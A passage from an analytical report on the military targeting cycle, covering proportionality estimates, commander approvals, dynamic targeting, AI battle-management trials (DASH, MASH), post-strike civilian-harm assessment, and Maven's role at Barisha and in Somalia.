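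The case for numerical estimates is much weaker if nobody compares them with what happened. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon replied that so many things affect civilian casualties that it generally wasn't practical to measure how well one estimation tool worked. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed strongly and said predicted and actual outcomes did differ. Lewis has the better argument, because the department can discover that its estimates are usually too low without isolating the effect of one program.

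Dorsey, too, wants militaries to compare estimates with results, using the same measures before and after a strike, which requires counting. Her objection is much weaker against a forecast that the military later checks than against a number that serves as an allowance.

### Could a model recommend on proportionality?

A model could help assess proportionality by estimating a fact, such as how many people are likely to be in a market at noon, or by rating the whole strike "proportionate" or "excessive". Developers can test the estimate if somebody counts the people in the market, but they have no similar count for testing the rating.

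To train a model to give verdicts, developers would need many past strikes labeled with the correct legal answer, but courts have ruled on very few. A model trained instead on records of what commanders approved would learn the commanders' habits. If commanders had regularly accepted too much harm, the model would too, and it would still score well when tested against the commanders' decisions.

Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit, so someone would have to specify for the model, directly or through its training examples, how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. That number changes with the plan. A bridge may matter a great deal tonight, because an enemy column is about to cross it, and hardly at all tomorrow. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available at the time, and much of that information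 may never have been entered in a database.

Commanders' judgments can't be scored for accuracy either, and two experienced commanders may disagree about the same strike. A model could at least treat similar cases alike, but it could also repeat the same error across far more strikes than one commander would ever decide. A commander can also explain the decision to a lawyer and answer for it afterwards, whereas an explanation written by a language model may not reflect how the model reached its rating.

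For these reasons, a military currently has no sound way to show that a model's judgment that a strike is proportionate should be trusted. More limited uses are easier to defend. Software could warn that the estimate omits a nearby clinic, or find similar past strikes and show the predicted and actual harm for each. It could also alert a commander that the harm accepted for minor targets has risen over the past month. Any of these could lead people to reconsider a strike. But the absence of a warning shouldn't count as a reason to approve the strike, because the software may lack the information that would have triggered one.

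## The commander's decision and the engagement

By the end of phase 3, staff have one or more feasible options for each target and an estimate of the harm each option would cause. The commander then decides which targets to act on.

### From the draft list to an approved plan

Component planners begin by collecting the results of the earlier phases. For each target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the development data, the expected effect of the available weapons, an estimate of collateral damage, and an attrition calculation, which is an estimate of the chance that the weapon will reach the target despite enemy defences, bad weather and mechanical failure. Targeteers condense each target's folder into a short brief, and planners then check which crews, aircraft and munitions are free. Planners also look for sensors to watch the target, though commanders have generally wanted more sensors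 than the services could supply.

The joint force commander normally hears a summary of a plan that the component commander has already approved. By then, staff have condensed the evidence twice, from folder to brief and from brief to summary, and could have dropped a caveat such as "no new imagery since March" either time. An investigator therefore needs the briefing as well as the folder to find out what the commander knew. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, it is imperative to keep formal records of the decision and the advice behind it in case of a legal challenge.

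Approval of the list doesn't guarantee a strike. If planners can't find a workable way to engage a target, the component commander can change the intended effect, try other means or accept a delay in achieving the objective. Units may also attack targets in a different order from the list, for example because of timing or a shortage of refuelling aircraft. Striking a low-ranked target first therefore doesn't necessarily mean that somebody ignored the commander's priorities.

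### Which approvals a commander can delegate

The joint force commander can delegate the prioritised target list to another officer, but that officer still can't approve sensitive targets. The commander can also assign authority in advance for engaging urgent targets, dividing it by area, mission or both.

NATO's chain of approval is longer. Under the 2016 doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. The joint force commander can approve targets within that level and let component commanders approve targets up to lower limits. Any target above the authorised level needs the Council's authority. Member countries often set their own limits too, and a senior national representative refers targets that exceed them to the home country. A strike by an allied aircraft may therefore need a national clearance that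 doesn't appear in the alliance's file.

Delegation moves the decision to another officer, but everyone involved keeps their own legal responsibility. According to NATO, those who carry out an attack must apply the law to the facts they have and to those they should reasonably have obtained. Recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are no excuse. For example, a pilot who sees children in the target's courtyard can't rely on approval from a commander who hadn't seen them.

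Some attacks do not require the target to be on a target list. NATO separates targeting from "combat engagement", in which tactical units coordinate fire against an adversary under the rules of engagement. A reviewer who finds no target folder should first check whether the attack was a combat engagement, which is subject to the law of war but not to the joint targeting cycle.

### What should send a target back

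An approval is based on the facts as staff understood them at the time. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, staff should ask during execution whether planned targets still contribute to the objectives, whether the recorded locations are accurate, and how the strike would affect other friendly operations. The table adds a list of changes that would undermine the earlier checks. Its last column is an interpretation of the doctrine.

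| What has changed | Why the approval may no longer hold | What staff should redo |
|---|---|---|
| How people use the site | It may have stopped being a military objective | Identification and validation, with new evidence |
| Who is nearby | The expected harm may be higher | The harm estimate and the proportionality judgement |
| The target's location | The strike could hit something else | The location check and the harm estimate |
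| The weapon | The estimate on file covers a different one | The harm estimate and the check against restrictions |
| The objective or guidance | The target may no longer serve a purpose | Validation and ranking |
| Friendly forces' positions | The strike could endanger them | Coordination with the other units |
| Nothing known, but much time has passed | The evidence may be out of date | Consultation with the intelligence agencies |

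A change of weapon is easy to overlook because the target stays the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate harm estimate for each type of weapon planners expect to use. If an aircraft breaks down and its replacement carries a different weapon, the old estimate doesn't cover the new strike. According to the doctrine, late changes can also accidentally breach an existing restriction.

### The last checks and the power to abort

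Once a unit has its orders, its planners work out the mission in detail. The headquarters pairs weapons with targets using standard figures, but the unit's planners may have newer performance data, so they need to see the assumptions behind the pairing. They should also have the reasoning behind the target's selection, because coordinates alone only let a crew check that it has found the right building. If the crew also knows that the building is supposed to be a busy command post, it can notice signs that it may not be one, such as a playground or a lack of vehicles and guards.

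During execution, planned targets go through the same steps as dynamic targets, from find to assess, but mostly to confirm earlier decisions. The mission may then continue, switch to another target, take on a different role or end.

Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, the duty to call off an unlawful attack includes stopping an engagement in progress if the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate.

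Whether anyone can stop a strike in time depends on how quickly information travels. Suppose an analyst needs four minutes to receive and interpret a new image, operations staff need three to decide, and relaying the order to the crew takes two. Headquarters then can't stop the strike in response to anything that happens in the last nine minutes before the crew is committed. Only the crew, or somebody watching live video with a direct line to them, could do that.

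In a war against a capable enemy, a crew may lose all contact with its commanders. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states that adversaries are expected to disrupt communications and that airmen should be able to carry out missions when cut off from higher command. A crew out of contact can't receive an order to abort, so its instructions should state beforehand what it must see, or must not see, to attack.

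Records of aborted missions are worth requesting along with records of strikes. If a command has carried out hundreds of strikes and never called one off at this stage, its targets may have been unusually stable, or nobody may really have been using the last check.

### A dynamic target, step by step

Because deliberate and dynamic targeting differ only in timing, a planned target can become an urgent one. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a set time to trap an enemy column. If the column moves faster than expected, the bridge may need an immediate strike.

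Suppose instead that a drone picks up a vehicle that could be a rocket launcher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide what follows into six steps:

1. Find. Staff decide whether the detection deserves attention as a possible target. They can treat it as urgent, pass it to deliberate targeting, keep watching or discard it. If it turns out to be something protected, they can add it to the no-strike list.
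2. Fix. Sensors focus on the vehicle to establish what it is and exactly where it is. Staff also estimate how long the opportunity will last. Positive identification is an output of this step.
3. Track. Sensors follow the vehicle. If they lose it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step too.
4. Target. Operations staff validate the target, check it against the restrictions, estimate the civilian harm, compare ways of engaging it and coordinate with other units. The officer with authority to engage then decides.
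5. Engage. The unit receives the order and attacks, while continuing to check that nothing has changed.
6. Assess. Staff take a first look at the result. They don't normally recommend another attack on this evidence alone, but may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

NATO's 2016 version has a seventh step, "exploit", between engage and assess, for using any opportunity that the strike creates.

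If the launcher enters a tunnel and two similar vehicles come out, the earlier identification doesn't show which one is the launcher. Tracking software might attach the old label to either of them. The label would then look continuous on the screen, even though the evidence for it ended at the tunnel.

The next table shows what staff can shorten and which requirements they still have to meet. It combines the 2018 joint doctrine with the rules on vetting and harm estimates from the earlier phases.

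| Check | What staff can shorten | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | The detail of the description | Intelligence that meets the operational and legal requirements |
| Vetting | Often all of it, for a target nobody had listed | No fixed minimum, because vetting is optional |
| Validation | The time and the number of people involved | The commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement |
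| Ranking | The coordination board's review | Priorities that the commander set in advance |
| Protected and restricted sites | Nothing | A check against both lists |
| Harm estimate | The method, down to a field estimate by radio | Feasible precautions and a proportionality judgement |
| Positive identification | The time between detection and identification | Identification before the attack |
| Permission to attack | The length of the approval chain | A decision by someone with authority to engage |

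Vetting is compromised most, because even an expedited request can take longer than a dynamic strike allows. An unscheduled target may have been vetted earlier, but an unanticipated one probably won't have been, so the strike depends much more on the identification made that day.

The doctrine also allows one aircraft with both sensors and weapons to handle all six steps, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". This saves time when a launcher is about to fire. But the people who first identified the object may also be the ones who confirm it, and they are likely to repeat any mistake they made.

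Commanders can prepare for this pressure by deciding as much as possible in advance, including how much risk they will accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that in a major war a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower coordination. The graver threat can change the proportionality judgement because it increases the military advantage of a quick strike, but it doesn't make an uncertain identification more reliable.

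### Positive identification, and where allies place it

The joint doctrine describes positive identification by the methods that produce it: visual recognition, analysis of electronic signals, systems that distinguish friend from foe, and other physics-based techniques. These methods are good at showing what an object is, and may distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but they are much less helpful for establishing what people use a building for.

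The doctrine distinguishes positive identification from combat identification, which means characterising a detected object accurately enough to support the decision to engage. Staff obtain positive identification at the fix step. Combat identification must be in place before the attack and continues throughout it. A complete record would therefore show when each took place, especially if hours passed between them.

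Allies have disagreed about whether a planned target needs positive identification on the day of the engagement. NATO's 2016 doctrine stated that targeting staff obtain "final positive identification" during phase 5, without limiting this to dynamic targets. Italy entered a reservation, maintaining that positive identification belongs in phase 5 only in dynamic targeting, at the fix step. (The reservation cites paragraph 0209, but the sentence at issue is in 0208.) Italy didn't state when staff should identify a planned target, but presumably meant earlier, while they are developing it.

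Suppose analysts identified an ammunition depot three weeks before a strike, and the strike record has no identification from the day itself. A reviewer following NATO's text would see a gap, but under Italy's reading there may be none. The American doctrine of 2018 is closer to NATO's text in practice, since it runs planned targets through the same steps to confirm earlier decisions.

Italy's position is reasonable for a large bridge, which won't become something else in three weeks, but much less safe for a building that civilians could have moved into. The duty to call off an unlawful attack applies in both cases, but a force that doesn't check the target again is less likely to discover that an attack would be unlawful. NATO replaced the 2016 edition in 2021, so anyone reviewing a later coalition strike needs to check which national position applied at the time.

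### What software does at this stage

The Maven Smart System already ranks the available aircraft or weapons for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes Air Force trials of tools built only for this task. When a tasking order appeared, the software copied it and produced a ranked list of available units in the area, often with reasons. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during operations, could then choose from the list.

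A course of action is a plan for several units that sets the order in which they act. For example, a bomber might have several possible approaches, each needing different refuelling, surveillance or protection. A computer can quickly generate many versions of such a plan, which would be laborious for people.

A single plan can also use capabilities that different people control. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that the Air Force colonel in charge of the work said air battle managers have no authority to use space or cyber capabilities, though they prepare information for those who do. A battle manager who accepts a machine's plan may therefore have approved only part of it.

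Software can also compare new reports with the conditions an approval relied on, such as an empty road or a closed school, and alert staff when they change. In the earlier example, an instant alert that needed no analyst would cut the nine-minute delay to five. But the staff would decide without the analyst's judgement, and a false alert could cancel a sound strike. The alert also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the crew won't see it if it appears only in the target folder.

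### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested machine-generated options in Las Vegas in three two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, most of them from companies, built tools alongside military operators, and the Air Force compared results with and without the tools.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's release on the first trial, gives the clearest account of the design. Battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with their normal tools, then worked through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Because they used the software second, practice could explain some of the improvement, though practice alone probably wouldn't produce a sevenfold improvement.

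The second trial was about choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In the third, American, Canadian and British operators worked on full courses of action, as Henley describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The table gives the Air Force's own figures.

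| Trial | Task | Speed | Options | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions against an entity are possible, allowed and desirable | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | About the same as human staff |
| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon system to a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | About the same as human staff |
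| DASH 3, September | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for human staff | No ratio published | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for human staff |

Other figures for the second trial vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that they were about 400 times faster, based on a general's statement that the software produced 10 options in roughly eight seconds while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. These figures cover the time taken to generate options and exclude the time a person took to check them. The sevenfold gain in the first trial is more useful for judging a real headquarters because it measures the decisions of people and software working together.

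Checking the tools' solutions could take far longer than generating them. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, a person would need two and a half hours to check the solutions to a single problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, although the service said a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of 300 solutions would be invalid. The tools ranked their solutions, so the validity of the top few matters most in practice, but the service didn't publish that figure.

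Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that not all of the machines' plans would have worked, and that their faults were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. Human staff made mistakes too, so this is consistent with the claim of parity. But if the error rate stays the same while the number of options rises thirtyfold, the number of wrong options also rises thirtyfold.

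The third trial's comparison of 97 and 48 per cent sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average of each. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background material, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and reworked the text so that its software could use them.

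The trials didn't use classified networks or real performance data. The simulation couldn't fully reproduce weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in the third trial. He also said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

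More important for a reviewer, the second trial began with a target that somebody had already identified, so a tool could score perfectly even if the record behind the target was wrong. None of the three releases reports how often targets were misidentified, how accurately the tools predicted civilian harm, or how many invalid options the operators noticed and rejected. They also omit the number of operators tested, so outsiders can't tell how much the results might vary with another group.

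The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a larger experiment, MASH, which combined tools from the earlier trials. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the first results again showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was still under way. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that in another trial in July, teams built tools that recommend actions against targets as well as courses of action.

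## Assessment after a strike

Trials such as DASH score a tool's plans before anyone acts on them. In a real operation, staff learn a strike's effects, if at all, during combat assessment, the sixth phase of the cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this work into damage assessment, a review of how well the weapons performed, and a recommendation on whether to attack again. The Joint Targeting School still ran a five-day course on the subject in August 2026 (*Combat Assessment (CA) Course*, 2026).

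### Damage and effect

Analysts assess damage in three stages, starting with the part of the target that the weapon hit and ending with the whole system the target belonged to. The table also covers weapon performance and civilian harm. Its last row draws on both the doctrine and the Somali cases described below.

| Subject | Who assesses it | Main evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | The attacking unit and sensor operators report; the command's damage assessment cell makes the final judgement | Cockpit and weapon video, crew reports, ground observers | 1 to 2 hours after information arrives |
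| The target's function | Intelligence analysts, ideally with the person who developed the target | All available intelligence, compared with activity before the strike | 4 to 6 hours after information arrives |
| The target system | Specialists at the regional command or national agencies | Earlier reports and other intelligence, often intercepted signals | Daily reports |
| Weapon performance | Mainly operations staff | Actual results compared with the phase 3 prediction | Anything from a quick review to several years |
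| Civilian harm | Damage assessment staff at first; the command reviews later allegations | Military video, then reports from residents, journalists and monitoring groups | A day for a first statement, a year or so for a review |

The deadlines for the first two stages run from when information arrives, not from the strike. If cloud hides a target for three days after a strike, the first report can meet its deadline but still reach the people planning the next attack three days later than they need it.

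Physical damage is the easiest to see, though an enemy may hide or fake it. Analysts mark each assessment as confirmed, probable or possible. They then infer the effect on the target's function, often with little information, and estimate how long repairs will take. To judge the effect on function, they compare the target's activity before and after the strike, which gives them a rare chance to notice that it was misidentified. An analyst who finds no military activity at a "barracks" in the month before the strike has a reason to ask what the building was. An analyst assessing only physical damage has no such reason, because a misidentified building can still be recorded as "destroyed, confirmed".

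After a strike, staff compare the result with a measure they set beforehand, such as cutting a target's output by half, and may recommend another strike if the first fell short. A shortfall in damage gives them no new information about whether the target was lawful.

When analysts have no data, they usually leave the assessment blank or enter "unknown". But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also let them enter a predicted result as a placeholder. Analysts then refine it as they learn that the weapon was released or reached its coordinates. A commander may well prefer an estimate to a blank during a campaign. An auditor has to separate the estimates from the observations, because a bomb that reached its programmed coordinates may still have hit a misidentified building.

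### Who counts the civilians

Under doctrine, damage assessment includes collateral damage, but aerial video rarely shows who was inside a building or vehicle. Better evidence tends to come later, from people on the ground.

A strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 illustrates the delay. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, its first confirmed case of civilian deaths in the country, according to The Intercept (2019), a US news outlet. *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (The Intercept, 2023) published the military's inquiry. A task force had watched live video of everyone who got into the targeted pickup truck and logged each adult male. It mistook 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her 4-year-old daughter Mariam for one man, and never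 knew how many people it had killed. The inquiry found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

Reviews can also end without an answer. After strikes near Jamaame in November 2025, residents described civilian deaths and injuries, and a UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilians killed there over three days of air attacks and ground fighting. Nearly a year later Africa Command said that the information did not meet its standard, a preponderance of the evidence, as UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* relays from Al Jazeera. The command did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. (The network's figures don't separate air attacks from ground fighting, so they can't settle who killed whom either.)

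Under a "preponderance" standard, a command accepts a claim only if it is more likely true than not. If a command receives ten unrelated claims, each with a 40 per cent chance of being true, it would correctly reject all ten and record no harm, although on average four would be true. The recorded total will therefore be too low whenever many claims have some support but not enough to meet the standard.

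By late 2025 US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put the number at 91 to 167, counting deaths that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the local reporting to be fair. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, while the military has video and intercepts that outsiders can't see, so each side lacks some of the evidence that could correct its count. By February 2026 Africa Command had paused giving casualty estimates to reporters, according to Oladipo's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (2026).

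### Why a model's error rate depends on this work

To measure how often a model is wrong, someone has to check a representative sample of its outputs against evidence the model did not have. Few outputs can be checked this way in military operations, and those that can are not representative.

Take an invented model that proposes 1,000 targets. Reviewers reject 300, forces strike 400, and nobody ever gets to the other 300. Analysts later re-examine a random 100 of the strikes with new evidence and find that 5 hit the wrong thing. The command can reasonably say that about 5 per cent of its strikes were mistaken. It can't say the same of the model, because it has no answers for 600 of the proposals. If 40 per cent of the rejected proposals were wrong, and the ones nobody reached were as good as the ones struck, the number of wrong proposals is:

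(0.05 × 400) + (0.40 × 300) + (0.05 × 300) = 155

That is 15.5 per cent, three times the figure from the strikes. The 40 per cent is a guess, and would remain one unless somebody re-examined the rejected proposals. A rejection doesn't prove that the model was wrong, since reviewers also turn down genuine targets that are too close to civilians. The 1,000 also exclude real targets that the model missed.

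Even completed assessments can consistently undercount civilian deaths. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under relaxed US targeting standards, the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. In the April 2018 case, the command's first tally counted a woman and a child as combatants.

Suppose strikes kill 200 people, of whom 160 are fighters and 40 are civilians. Staff establish that 4 were civilians and record everyone else as a fighter by default. By this count 98 per cent of the dead were fighters, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If developers then use the 196 recorded fighters as training examples, 36 of them, or 18 per cent, are civilians. The next version of the model learns to flag more people like those 36. It may also score better than the old one if developers test it against the same records, because it has learned their mistakes.

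A model trained on strike results could learn from labels that nobody verified, because training treats the labels as correct. It isn't public whether the US military has trained any model on such results. Lavender's training data reportedly had a similar fault from the start, because they included civil defence workers. The simplest protection is a separate label for people whose status nobody established, so that developers can keep them out of the training data. Predicted damage also needs to be labelled separately and kept out, or a model could learn from another model's forecast as if it were an observed result.

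### The Barisha strike

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Most American sensors were watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Katrina Manson's book on the project first disclosed Maven's role in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published jointly with The Intercept, relies on the book for its account of that role.

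One of the men in the vehicle, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

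On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Any mistake was in judging the people inside to be a threat, and the published account doesn't include the commander's basis for that judgment. But without the detection, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. Even a detector that is never wrong about vehicles can lead to more civilian deaths if people treat what it finds as hostile.

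The later assessment of the strike also affects what a model could learn from it. A database could list the detection as a success if the military's rejection is right. But if Barakat is right, the entry is a civilian-harm case, and a model trained on it as a success would learn from a labeling error.

### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation, published on 18 November 2026, also covers a whole campaign. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

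| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or nearly two thirds. The other 19 come from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

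The evidence that strikes became more harmful is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The recorded rate of harm rose from 1 in 7 of 64 strikes (about 9) to 1 in 5 of 153 (about 31). If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Looser rules could explain both parts of the increase. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above*, citing the New York Times, reports that forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabab, even if that person did not threaten the United States, and that they needed less vetting by other agencies. Forces would carry out more strikes if they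 could target more people, and each strike would kill more civilians if they could attack with less certainty.

The timing also fits this explanation. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) dates the sharp rise in reported strikes to the directive, nine months before Maven arrived. A January 2018 count in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* found at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven was present only at the very end of Trump's first year. The Intercept (2019), drawing on Amnesty's research, reports that a strike killed three civilian men near their fields on 12 November 2017, when the new rules were in force but Maven had not yet arrived. The official totals for Somalia were 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 by mid-March 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes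 Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Africa Command attributed the growth to Somali partners getting better at gathering information for new targets.

None of this rules out Maven as a cause. About a third of the "before" period and all of the "after" period fell under the looser rules, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effects of Maven and the rules. Maven and the rules may also have worked together, because software that finds more targets has a larger effect when forces are allowed to attack more of them. In that case, Maven would have increased harm partly by increasing the number of strikes, and subtracting the rise in strikes would hide part of its effect. Shabibi does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and without that information nobody can compare strikes with and without Maven under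 the same rules.

The counts are uncertain partly because other forces were also bombing Somalia. According to Horn Diplomat, a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017 listed only 14 as US-supported, so Airwars or its sources may have attributed some strikes to the wrong air force. Researchers also paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, which could have increased the number of documented deaths.

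Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports that Airwars estimated a fall of about 75 per cent from 2020 in civilian harm from airstrikes there. Unless the military withdrew Maven from Somalia, which no published account suggests, harm both rose and fell while the software was in use, which is evidence against a simple link between the two. A later investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism covered 884 air operations in four countries and linked civilian casualties to the rules on authorising strikes, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. The investigation also used Airwars' data, so it isn't an independent check. The rules still seem the better-supported explanation, but Maven's contribution is unknown.

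### The case that AI reduces harm

AI could prevent some civilian deaths, because many civilians die when nobody notices them and detectors are designed to find things in video. At Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. It could also detect a family car approaching a target, or help an analyst see that one of the "adult males" in a pickup is carrying a child. Faster searching could give staff more time to watch a site before attacking it, if commanders don't use that time for more strikes.

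The evidence offered that Maven protects civilians is thin. In reply to Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no data. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, and Maven has reportedly improved a great deal since. Better detection would still not show that fewer civilians die. Crediting Maven with the fall in harm after 2020 has the same flaw as blaming it for the earlier rise.

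In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of current AI, argues that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically, and that the answer may differ from task to task. The military could start by running a detector on video it already has from before strikes known to have killed civilians, and counting how often the software would have pointed out the civilians in time. It would also need recordings from strikes that harmed no civilians, to count false alarms. The test would depend on accurate civilian-harm assessments, since a strike that killed five civilians but was recorded as killing five "terrorists" would go into the wrong group.

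## How automation changes the order and pace of decisions

Automated tools change the order of the reviews before a strike and how long staff can spend on each. These reviews have to provide most of the protection against a mistaken target, because evidence about who died may take a year to arrive.

### One target, before and after

The table follows a single target through both versions of the process. In the "Without" version, staff used databases and calculation programs, which they already had in 2018, but moved the information from one program to the next themselves. The details come from Probasco, CSIS, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

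| Step | Without automated tools | With automated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An analyst watches video or reads reports and picks something out | A detector marks objects and an analyst looks at what it marked |
| Describe | The analyst collects data from separate systems, sometimes on paper | Software gathers the data into one entry on a map |
| Check | One office finishes and passes the folder to the next | Several offices can open the same entry at once |
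| Match | Staff compare the available units by hand | Software ranks the available units |
| Approve | The commander hears a briefing | The commander or a delegate can see the recommendation in the same program |
| Order | Staff write and send the orders | Software formats and sends them after approval |
| Assess | Reports arrive separately | Staff can store the results in the same program |

The manual process caused its own mistakes, since a person retyping a location could get a digit wrong. But each transfer also put the target in front of someone who could ask about it.

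Blanchard and Bruun (2025) map autonomous weapons and AI decision support onto a simplified targeting cycle in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The cycle has four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in mission execution. Decision support can appear in all four phases, although its use in setting goals is probably still more aspiration than practice. Because the cycle has no separate phase for the commander's decision, it shows where the tools operate more clearly than where somebody can stop them.

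The mapping also distinguishes an autonomous weapon's mistake, which does harm unless something intervenes, from a decision-support system's mistake, which does harm only if a person acts on it.

### Steps that run at the same time

Doctrine has long allowed staff to work on several phases at once, and software makes this much easier. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, users of a decision-support system can set up a workflow to be parallel or highly sequential.

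Suppose a target needs a 30-minute identification check, a 20-minute weapons comparison, a 40-minute harm estimate and a 10-minute legal review. These take 100 minutes in sequence, or 40 if they all start at once. Now suppose that after 30 minutes the analyst changes the description from "barracks" to "barracks, partly in civilian use". If the steps all started at once, the lawyer approved the old description 20 minutes before the change, whereas a legal review done last would start after 90 minutes and use the new description.

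Software could fix this by cancelling any approval that relied on a description that has since changed. Somebody has to build that rule in.

The head of each office used to decide whether a record was ready for the next reviewer, and did so by handing over the folder. In a parallel workflow, whoever configures the software makes that decision once, for all targets.

### Nominations that outrun review

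When analysts found targets by hand, nominating and reviewing both took skilled labour, so neither could get far ahead of the other. A detector speeds up nomination without adding any reviewers. Craig Jones, a researcher on military lawyers, told Democracy Now! that analysts at bases in the United States nominate some targets and pass them to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which has to check the intelligence again. Faster tools for those analysts would lengthen the queue of targets waiting for CENTCOM's check.

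To keep up with 300 nominations a day, the agencies would need to vet targets 150 times as fast as the 2017 limit on routine requests allowed, though the limit may well be higher now.

Evidence also ages while a target waits for review. If software proposes 500 targets a day and staff can review 200, 3,000 will be waiting after ten days, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 15 days. To stop the queue from growing, the command can hire more reviewers, leave most proposals unread or cut the time for each review by 60 per cent.

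If staff can't read everything, someone has to decide what they read first. Analysts used to do this by choosing which site to study, but whoever wrote the ranking rule now largely decides because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a tool that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees.

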